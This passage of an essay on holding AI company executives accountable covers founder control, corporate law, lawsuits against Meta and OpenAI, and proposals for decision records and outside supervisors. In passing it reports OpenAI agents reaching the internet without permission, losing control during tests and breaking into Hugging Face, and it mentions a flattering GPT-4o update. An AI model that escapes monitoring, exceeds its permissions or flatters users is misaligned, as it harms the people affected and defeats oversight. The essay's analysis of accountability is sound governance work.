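But voting control protects a founder only from shareholders. Anthropic had promised to pay about $70.7 billion, mostly for computing, in the twelve months after September 2026, and several hundred billion more in later years. It raised about $117 billion from the share sale and a private sale alongside it, so for a while it can afford to put less weight on revenue. After that, even a founder with 50.1 percent of the votes will have to sell enough AI to cover the company's costs. Employees can also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did after its board fired Sam Altman in 2023.

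Investors don't seem to suffer much from founder control. Lichtenberg reports that Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that technology companies with unequal votes beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with equal votes trailed by 2.4 points. This may be because the founders of the best companies are the ones who can demand extra votes. Good returns for shareholders also don't show that a company treated anyone else well.

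The main objection to founder voting control is that it also protects reckless founders. Musk was reportedly unhappy about restrictions on Grok's image tools, and no shareholder or director could have made him keep them. Founder control lets a leader act on his own judgement, which is valuable only if his judgement is better than that of the shareholders and directors he can overrule.

A reckless founder can also add more risk than a cautious one can remove, because risk can't fall below zero. Suppose ordinary shareholders control ten companies and would accept a 5 percent chance of disaster at each. The chance of at least one disaster is about 40 percent. If founders control all ten instead, and five accept only 2 percent while the other five accept 15 percent, that chance rises to about 60 percent, even though half the companies have become safer.

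These numbers are based on the assumption that shareholders are fairly cautious. If they would also accept 15 percent, founder control would make the world safer. It is hard to know how cautious shareholders are, because no shareholder vote has yet decided whether a leading AI company should release a dangerous model.

Founder control also raises the question of who succeeds the founder. Altman testified that when OpenAI's founders were discussing who should run it, they asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died. Musk, he said, replied that maybe it should pass to his children. Musk was suing Altman at the time of the testimony, so Altman's account may be unflattering, but the founders' question is a fair one to ask of any founder. Altman said OpenAI's founders had wanted to avoid giving one person control over very powerful AI, "no matter how good their intents are".

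Fan and Nguyen, two law professors, propose changing corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on their boards. This would help at companies whose directors have no such duty today. But a founder with most of the votes would choose the committee's directors and could replace them if they blocked a launch. To constrain Zuckerberg or Musk, the law would also have to let someone else appoint the members or stop the founder from removing them.

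Many large investors favour an expiry date for founders' extra votes. This would stop a founder from keeping control for life, but it would normally hand control to the company's shareholders, who might want to take more risks than the founder did. An expiry date would do more for safety at a company like Anthropic, where a trust would still choose most of the board after the founders had gone.

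## Whether executives who knew are held to account

Shareholders can't remove Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk, so if either overrides a serious objection, any penalty will probably have to come from outside his company. Courts and regulators can make a leader explain his decision and face consequences for it, but often one happens without the other. In May 2026, Sam Altman had to answer questions under oath about his honesty, but the court imposed no penalty on him. A company can also pay a large fine without anyone learning who made the decision.

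Rosenbacke and colleagues use "answerability" to mean having to explain a decision. They argue that it amounts to accountability only if the explanation can lead to consequences such as correction, compensation or punishment. There is an accountability gap when leaders knew of a breach and nobody with power over the decision has to answer for it or bear a consequence. A fine on the company doesn't necessarily close this gap, because the shareholders pay it.

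### Many hands and moral crumple zones

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in government. So many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. AI companies have the same problem. Many people worked on OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, and the company hasn't named the person who approved it. Almost all of those involved could truthfully say that the harm also depended on other people's work.

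Thompson thought each person should answer for what they did or failed to do, unless they were compelled or had a good excuse for not knowing. He rejected automatically blaming the person at the top, because this tends to become a ritual in which the leader "takes full responsibility" and carries on as before. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because this lets off the individuals who contributed most. Judging each person separately takes more work than either, but it can distinguish a leader who overrode a warning from one who never received it.

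The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company that built it.

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to take over if the software failed, but she was looking at her phone. Federal investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian, partly because Uber hadn't designed it to handle people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency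 braking while Uber's software was driving, and had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

The investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, and prosecutors charged no Uber executive. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

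Five days before the crash, an Uber manager, Robbie Miller, had emailed executives that the cars were routinely in accidents and that several drivers didn't seem to have been properly vetted or trained. The Information reported on the email that December, and Uber responded that it would resume road tests only after making safety improvements. Five days may have been too short to act on Miller's email, and it isn't clear which executives read it in that time. But the executives were in a much better position than Vasquez to fix the problems he described.

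Vasquez bore some of the blame, because she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. But people who monitor a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention, which is a good reason to have two operators in the car. It was also much easier to prove what she had been doing than what any executive had known.

Something similar could happen with AI agents. The last people who could have stopped OpenAI's agents in June 2026 were the on-call staff who let the test continue. Only a longer investigation would reach the executives who, according to The New York Times, had answered warnings about monitoring by talking about the schedule.

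### What the law requires an executive to have known

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf. Under the 1996 Caremark decision, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them, and must not consciously ignore what they learn from it. Shareholders have to show that the directors knew they were failing in this duty, so even gross carelessness isn't enough. The judge in Caremark called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

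Such claims have become somewhat easier to bring. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a case proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream company whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that officers have a similar duty to monitor risks within their areas of responsibility. The head of an AI product could therefore be liable for ignoring warnings about it, even if they are not a director.

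But courts have mostly applied Caremark to companies that broke the law, while releasing a dangerous model may be legal. Any money shareholders win goes to the company rather than to the people it hurt.

For lawful decisions, executives can usually rely on the business judgment rule. Judges presume that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in the company's interests, and won't second-guess a decision just because it turned out badly. Knowing about a risk can therefore help a director's defence. A director who read the safety team's warning, discussed it and voted to launch can show that she was well informed, while a director who never asked for the warning may look negligent. The rule was meant to protect the managers shareholders chose from being judged in hindsight, not to protect the public. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026),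 an article about companies that adopt AI, describes directors' duty to act in the company's best interests as flexible but "rarely enforced".

People who were hurt can sue too. Executives can be liable for wrongs they personally ordered or took part in, but not for everything the company does. In California, they may also be liable if they knew or should have known about a hazard under their control and negligently failed to deal with it.

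A California jury can award punitive damages on top of compensation if there is clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes despicable conduct by someone who knows it is likely to hurt people and wilfully carries on. To make a company pay punitive damages for an employee's conduct, the victim must show that an officer, a director or a "managing agent" took part in it, approved it or knowingly disregarded the danger. A managing agent is someone with enough independent authority to set company policy, so a head of generative AI might count but a tester wouldn't.

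The responsible corporate officer doctrine requires the least knowledge. Under US food and drug law, the government can prosecute an executive who had the power to prevent a violation and didn't, even if he was unaware of it. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, who was fined a total of $250 over rats in a warehouse. More recently, two egg-company executives received three-month prison sentences after a salmonella outbreak.

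In the case of Meta's AI companions, whether executives are held to account depends heavily on which legal doctrine is applied. Staff asked for parental controls in early 2024. According to an employee's message reported by Reuters, leaders of the generative AI group refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

| Legal route | Who would have to pay or face punishment | What the executive must have known | How the Meta facts fit |
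|---|---|---|---|
| Caremark | Directors or officers | That they were failing in their duty | Weakly, because Zuckerberg reportedly ordered some limits |
| Personal liability to victims | The executive | At least facts that should have alerted him to the danger | Only with better evidence of what he decided |
| Punitive damages in California | Usually the company | That the conduct was likely to hurt people | Possibly, even if another senior leader made the decision |
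| Responsible corporate officer | The executive | Nothing, for some offences | Zuckerberg had the power to act, but food and drug law doesn't cover chatbots |

A Caremark claim would need evidence that Zuckerberg knew Meta was breaking the law, or that the board had no real way to monitor child safety. His reported instruction to keep explicit companions away from younger users suggests he was at least trying to manage the danger. If the companions were legal, the business judgment rule would probably protect his decision to set looser rules than his staff wanted.

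Shareholders have taken Zuckerberg to trial on similar grounds before. They accused him and other Facebook leaders of letting the company break a privacy agreement with the US government, and sought $8 billion. The parties settled on the second day of the trial, in July 2025, so the judge never decided what Zuckerberg had known.

A family seeking punitive damages from Meta might not have to prove whether Zuckerberg or the AI group's leaders refused the controls, because either could be senior enough to make the company liable. This eases the problem of many hands only in claims against the company. To hold Zuckerberg personally liable, the family would still need better evidence than a colleague's third-hand reference to a "Mark decision".

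### What courts and regulators have done

New Mexico's child safety lawsuit originally named Meta and Zuckerberg. In May 2024, Judge Bryan Biedscheid dropped Zuckerberg from the case but said this could change with the evidence (Bryan, 2024, *Mark Zuckerberg's request to be dropped from a lawsuit*). A federal judge had dismissed him from about two dozen other suits the month before (GigaLaw, *Judge Dismisses Zuckerberg from Lawsuits Accusing Meta of Addiction*).

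The case against Meta continued, and in March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. In August, Biedscheid ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly to pay for treating young people. Meta said it would appeal both decisions (Hendrix, 2026, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*). It said it was confident in its record of protecting teenagers and accused its critics of misrepresenting the facts.

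Meta must also stop its chatbots from having romantic or sexualised conversations with under-18s in New Mexico, and stop adults from using them to simulate such conversations with a minor. Zuckerberg had reportedly agreed in February 2024 that adults shouldn't be able to simulate them. The restriction for under-18s goes further than his reported instructions. But the order sets no deadline for introducing the new safeguards, according to *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026). The five-year compliance period also pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond, according to PPC Land.

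The two sums total $942 million. Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026), so the total equals less than six days of profit. Ortutay and Yu (2026) report that Meta's shares fell by half a percent after the August ruling. Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of the company, so he indirectly bears about $122 million of the cost, but a shareholder with the same stake who had opposed the decisions would bear the same amount.

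In a separate case about Facebook's privacy promises, another New Mexico judge, Francis Mathew, ordered Meta on 21 October 2026 to pay a far larger penalty of $25 billion, or about five months' profit. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that Mathew relied on 26 deceptive statements, many of them by Zuckerberg or his former deputy, Sheryl Sandberg. Mathew found that Facebook continued to make its promises after employees warned that it couldn't keep them. Meta argued that the state hadn't shown that anyone in New Mexico saw the statements, relied on them or suffered harm. The state's attorney general says Meta has signalled that it will appeal.

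Meta's consumer protection penalties were for misleading people, not for overriding its staff. In the child safety case, the state accused Meta of calling its platforms safe despite repeated internal warnings, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). A company that ignored the same warnings but made no promises about safety might have escaped this part of the case. That gives companies a reason to be honest, but also to say less about safety in public. The nuisance ruling avoids this problem because it concerns the harm itself.

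Regulators responded quickly to the sexualised images from Musk's chatbot, Grok. In January 2026 Britain's Ofcom and the European Commission opened formal investigations into X, and California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing non-consensual sexual images. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, and the Commission up to 6 percent under the EU's Digital Services Act. French prosecutors came closer to holding individuals responsible. In February they searched X's Paris offices and summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, for voluntary interviews. The summons required them at most to explain themselves and was not a finding of guilt. X denied wrongdoing and called the search politically motivated.

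OpenAI faces the largest group of new lawsuits over AI. California sued it on 16 November 2026 for unfair competition and public nuisance over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI knowingly built advanced models without adequate safeguards, and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

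California named the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's business and "Does 1-100" as defendants, but not Altman. The Does are placeholders for people or companies the state hasn't yet identified, so it could add executives later. The state wants a court order to change OpenAI's conduct, repayment of money that people lost, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total penalty may depend more on how the court counts violations than on the amount per violation. Each defendant would owe at most $200,000 in penalties if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, but up to $25 billion if each of 10 million misled users did.

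Four days earlier, four nonprofit groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to block their development of AI models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The groups named no executives as defendants, but their complaint, published by Platkin LLP, relies heavily on chief executives' statements. It quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon".

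General warnings like these are weak evidence that a leader knew a particular model was unsafe. If courts treated every public warning as an admission of that knowledge, executives would have a strong reason to stop warning people.

Other plaintiffs have also named Altman as a defendant. Florida sued him and OpenAI in June, accusing them of releasing a product they knew could harm consumers. Suzanne Adams' estate sued in December 2025 after her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and himself following long conversations with ChatGPT. The estate alleges that Altman "personally overrode safety objections and rushed the product to market", according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it would review the filings. Tech Justice Law describes another suit naming Altman, over the suicide of a man called Joshua in August 2025.

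The allegation in the Adams case, if true, describes an override. But the published reporting on GPT-4o doesn't establish that Altman overruled anyone, so the estate will probably need internal documents or testimony to prove it. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a related suit by Soelberg's own estate. The ruling was about whether that suit could continue alongside the state case, not whether Altman is liable.

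Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. They filed separately, but *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they share lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical, so their allegations shouldn't count as eight independent pieces of evidence. OpenAI has said it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with states on policy.

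Musk's suit against Altman and OpenAI reached a verdict, though the case was about OpenAI's change from a nonprofit rather than the safety of a product. After three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing. The judge agreed and dismissed his claims on 18 May 2026 without deciding whether they were true (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

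| Case | Chief executive among the defendants | Position |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico v. Meta, child safety | Zuckerberg, until May 2024 | $942 million against Meta; Meta said it would appeal |
| Musk v. Altman | Altman | Judge dismissed it as too late, May 2026 |
| Adams and Soelberg estates v. OpenAI | Altman | Judge let the federal case continue, April 2026 |
| Florida v. OpenAI | Altman | Filed June 2026 |
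| Nonprofits v. five AI companies | None | Filed 12 November 2026 |
| California v. OpenAI | None so far | Filed 16 November 2026 |

No chief executive has yet personally paid a penalty in any of these cases. Some are only months old, and plaintiffs may have sued too late or accused the wrong person. But the trials have done much more to make executives and companies disclose what happened than to hold individual leaders accountable. Deadlines for suing could make this worse, because evidence that a leader overrode concerns often takes years to emerge. The messages about Meta's companions were nearly two years old when the public first saw them.

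### Naming whoever overrode a warning

Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to create a record before each consequential decision. It would list who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still stop or undo the action. Someone would later add the outcome. An outside supervisor would read the full record, while the public would see a summary that named anyone who had overridden a warning but not the objector.

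If something then went badly wrong, reviewers would judge how the leader made the decision, not how it turned out. They would ask whether she disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and did not retaliate against the critic. A leader who did all this and was unlucky would have a good defence. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of review, so they have an interest in its adoption.

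Such a record would have helped with several of the disputed decisions. At Meta, it would have either given Zuckerberg's own reasons for refusing parental controls or shown that he had never refused them. At OpenAI, it would have named the person who approved the update that made the model flatter users, and shown whether that person had heard about the discussion on Slack.

The record would have helped in the case of Google's Bard only if it had begun early enough. If Google had started it at the senior leaders' meeting, it might have contained only the edited version of the reviewers' warning. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want the record to include earlier decisions, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor.

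A record of decisions would be harder to apply to the Hugging Face case. It can't capture a danger if nobody realises there is a decision to make, and in May nobody at OpenAI seems to have understood what the agents were doing. It might have captured the on-call staff's choice to let the test continue on 27 June. But naming only those staff would have left them with blame that others shared, so the record should also name whoever decided how much monitoring the tests would have.

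Any company could start keeping these records without waiting for its rivals. But a company can record an override and do nothing about it, so somebody outside the company needs the power to act on what the records show.

### An outsider who can halt a release

Bank supervisors work closely with a bank but don't depend on it for their pay. They can question the bank, then warn it, then issue an order, and ultimately they can freeze a product or make the bank raise more capital. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have let in can examine and report, but the companies haven't given them the power to stop anything.

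Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, from which an independent body would pay a team inside each company. The team could stop the company from starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain level of ability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox. The company couldn't dismiss whoever held this power.

A supervisor might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because in late May, more than a month before the attack, OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission. But the supervisor would have had to hear about it from the staff or be watching the same systems. Like the companies' safety frameworks, the proposed list misses harms that don't depend on unusually powerful models or escaped agents, so it would have done nothing about Grok's undressing of women or Meta's companions.

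Powerful supervisors also fail. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. US regulators let Boeing check much of the 737 MAX itself, and two crashes killed 346 people. An AI supervisor would also have the problem that most people who understand the newest models have worked, or would like to work, for the companies that build them.

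The New Mexico case suggests courts will be reluctant to create such a supervisor. The state asked for a child safety monitor at Meta, and Biedscheid refused. He compared Meta to a polluting factory and said the state wanted the monitor to choose which pollutants to test for, set acceptable levels and make the owner manufacture a different product. A legislature could avoid this objection by writing the standards itself and leaving the supervisor to enforce them. A contract between the companies and an independent body could take effect sooner, but it would bind only the companies that signed it. The most reckless company is probably the least likely to sign.

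### Personal duties for senior managers

Britain has tried to make individual bankers answer for particular risks. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission said that top bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Since 2016, the senior managers regime has required each bank to give regulators a statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager for failing to take the steps someone in their position could reasonably have taken to prevent it.

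The regulator doesn't have to prove that the manager knew about the problem. This addresses both the problem of many hands and wilful blindness, because the manager has accepted responsibility in advance and gains nothing by avoiding the facts. Under a similar rule, one Meta executive would have had to answer for the companions' effects on children and explain what they did about the request for parental controls, even if someone else had refused it.

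The punishments so far have been fairly mild. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that criticised a colleague. He kept his job. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 for not doing enough to check that a supplier was ready for the bank's move to a new computer system in 2018. The move locked many customers out of their accounts. His case is the nearest equivalent to a premature AI launch, but his fine was less than one five-hundredth of the £48.65 million that TSB paid.

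It is less clear whether the regime has made banks safer. In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, about 95 percent of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. But firms may not want to tell their regulator that its rules don't work, and they didn't have to show that fewer things had gone wrong.

Better evidence comes from a study of nineteenth-century New England bankers by the economists Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran. These bankers could lose their own money if their banks failed. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the laws took effect, so bankers who married later had less to lose. Their banks took more risk than those of bankers who married earlier, and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. This supports the idea that personal liability makes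 leaders more careful, though losing the family's wealth is a much bigger threat than most modern fines.

A senior managers regime for AI would also need clear rules to enforce. British regulators can punish a manager for a failure in their area only if the bank broke a requirement there, though they can also punish managers who personally break the regulators' conduct rules, as Staley did. The US has few requirements about which models a company may release, and no similar conduct rules for AI executives. Without either kind of rule, a regulator could identify who approved a dangerous model but have no breach to punish. Britain's Online Safety Act already imposes some personal duties at technology companies, and certain managers can be criminally liable if their company fails to give Ofcom information it has demanded.

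### Does liability discourage written warnings?

The usual objection to personal liability is that people will stop writing things down. An executive who could lose her savings because of an email may tell her staff to phone her instead of writing. Rosenbacke and colleagues also warn that people who face too much personal exposure will choose whichever decision is easiest to defend.

It is realistic to worry that employees will write less about known problems if their messages can be used as evidence. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had breached, and its head of security, Tim Brown. The Commission quoted employees' internal messages about weak security, and other security chiefs warned that this would discourage frank discussion. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the Commission dropped the rest in 2025.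 The security chiefs had an obvious interest in avoiding liability, so their warnings don't prove that anyone wrote less.

Google's behaviour is stronger evidence, but it also shows that companies may fail to keep records even when executives don't face personal liability. Judges in two competition cases criticised Google for letting employees' chat messages be deleted automatically when it should have been preserving them. Both cases were against the company rather than individual executives. Companies already have good reasons to avoid creating written records, so the question is how much worse personal liability would make the problem.

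Whether executives who knew of a risk are held to account depends on what the law punishes. Suppose a launch has a 10 percent chance of seriously hurting users, and the law fines an executive $10 million only if users are hurt and she had read a written warning. Reading the warning raises her expected fine from zero to $1 million, so she has a financial incentive to make sure nobody sends it.

Now suppose that the law fines her the same amount unless she took reasonable steps to find and reduce the danger. If she stays ignorant, her expected fine is $1 million, and her best defence is a written warning followed by a written answer. British bankers work under a similar rule, which gives them a reason to keep records of what they did. Liability for what an executive actually knew is therefore much more likely to discourage written warnings than liability for failing to find out.

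Under a duty to find out, managers may produce excessive paperwork to protect themselves, and a serious warning could get lost in it. The company could also send sensitive discussions through its lawyers and claim that they are confidential. Lawmakers could partly address these problems by requiring a short record for each major release. If the record were missing, the law would presume that the responsible executive had failed to take reasonable steps. Britain originally planned to make senior managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before the regime began, after objections that it was unfair to presume them guilty. A presumption that applied only when the record was missing would be easier to defend, since an executive could avoid it by writing down what she had decided and why.
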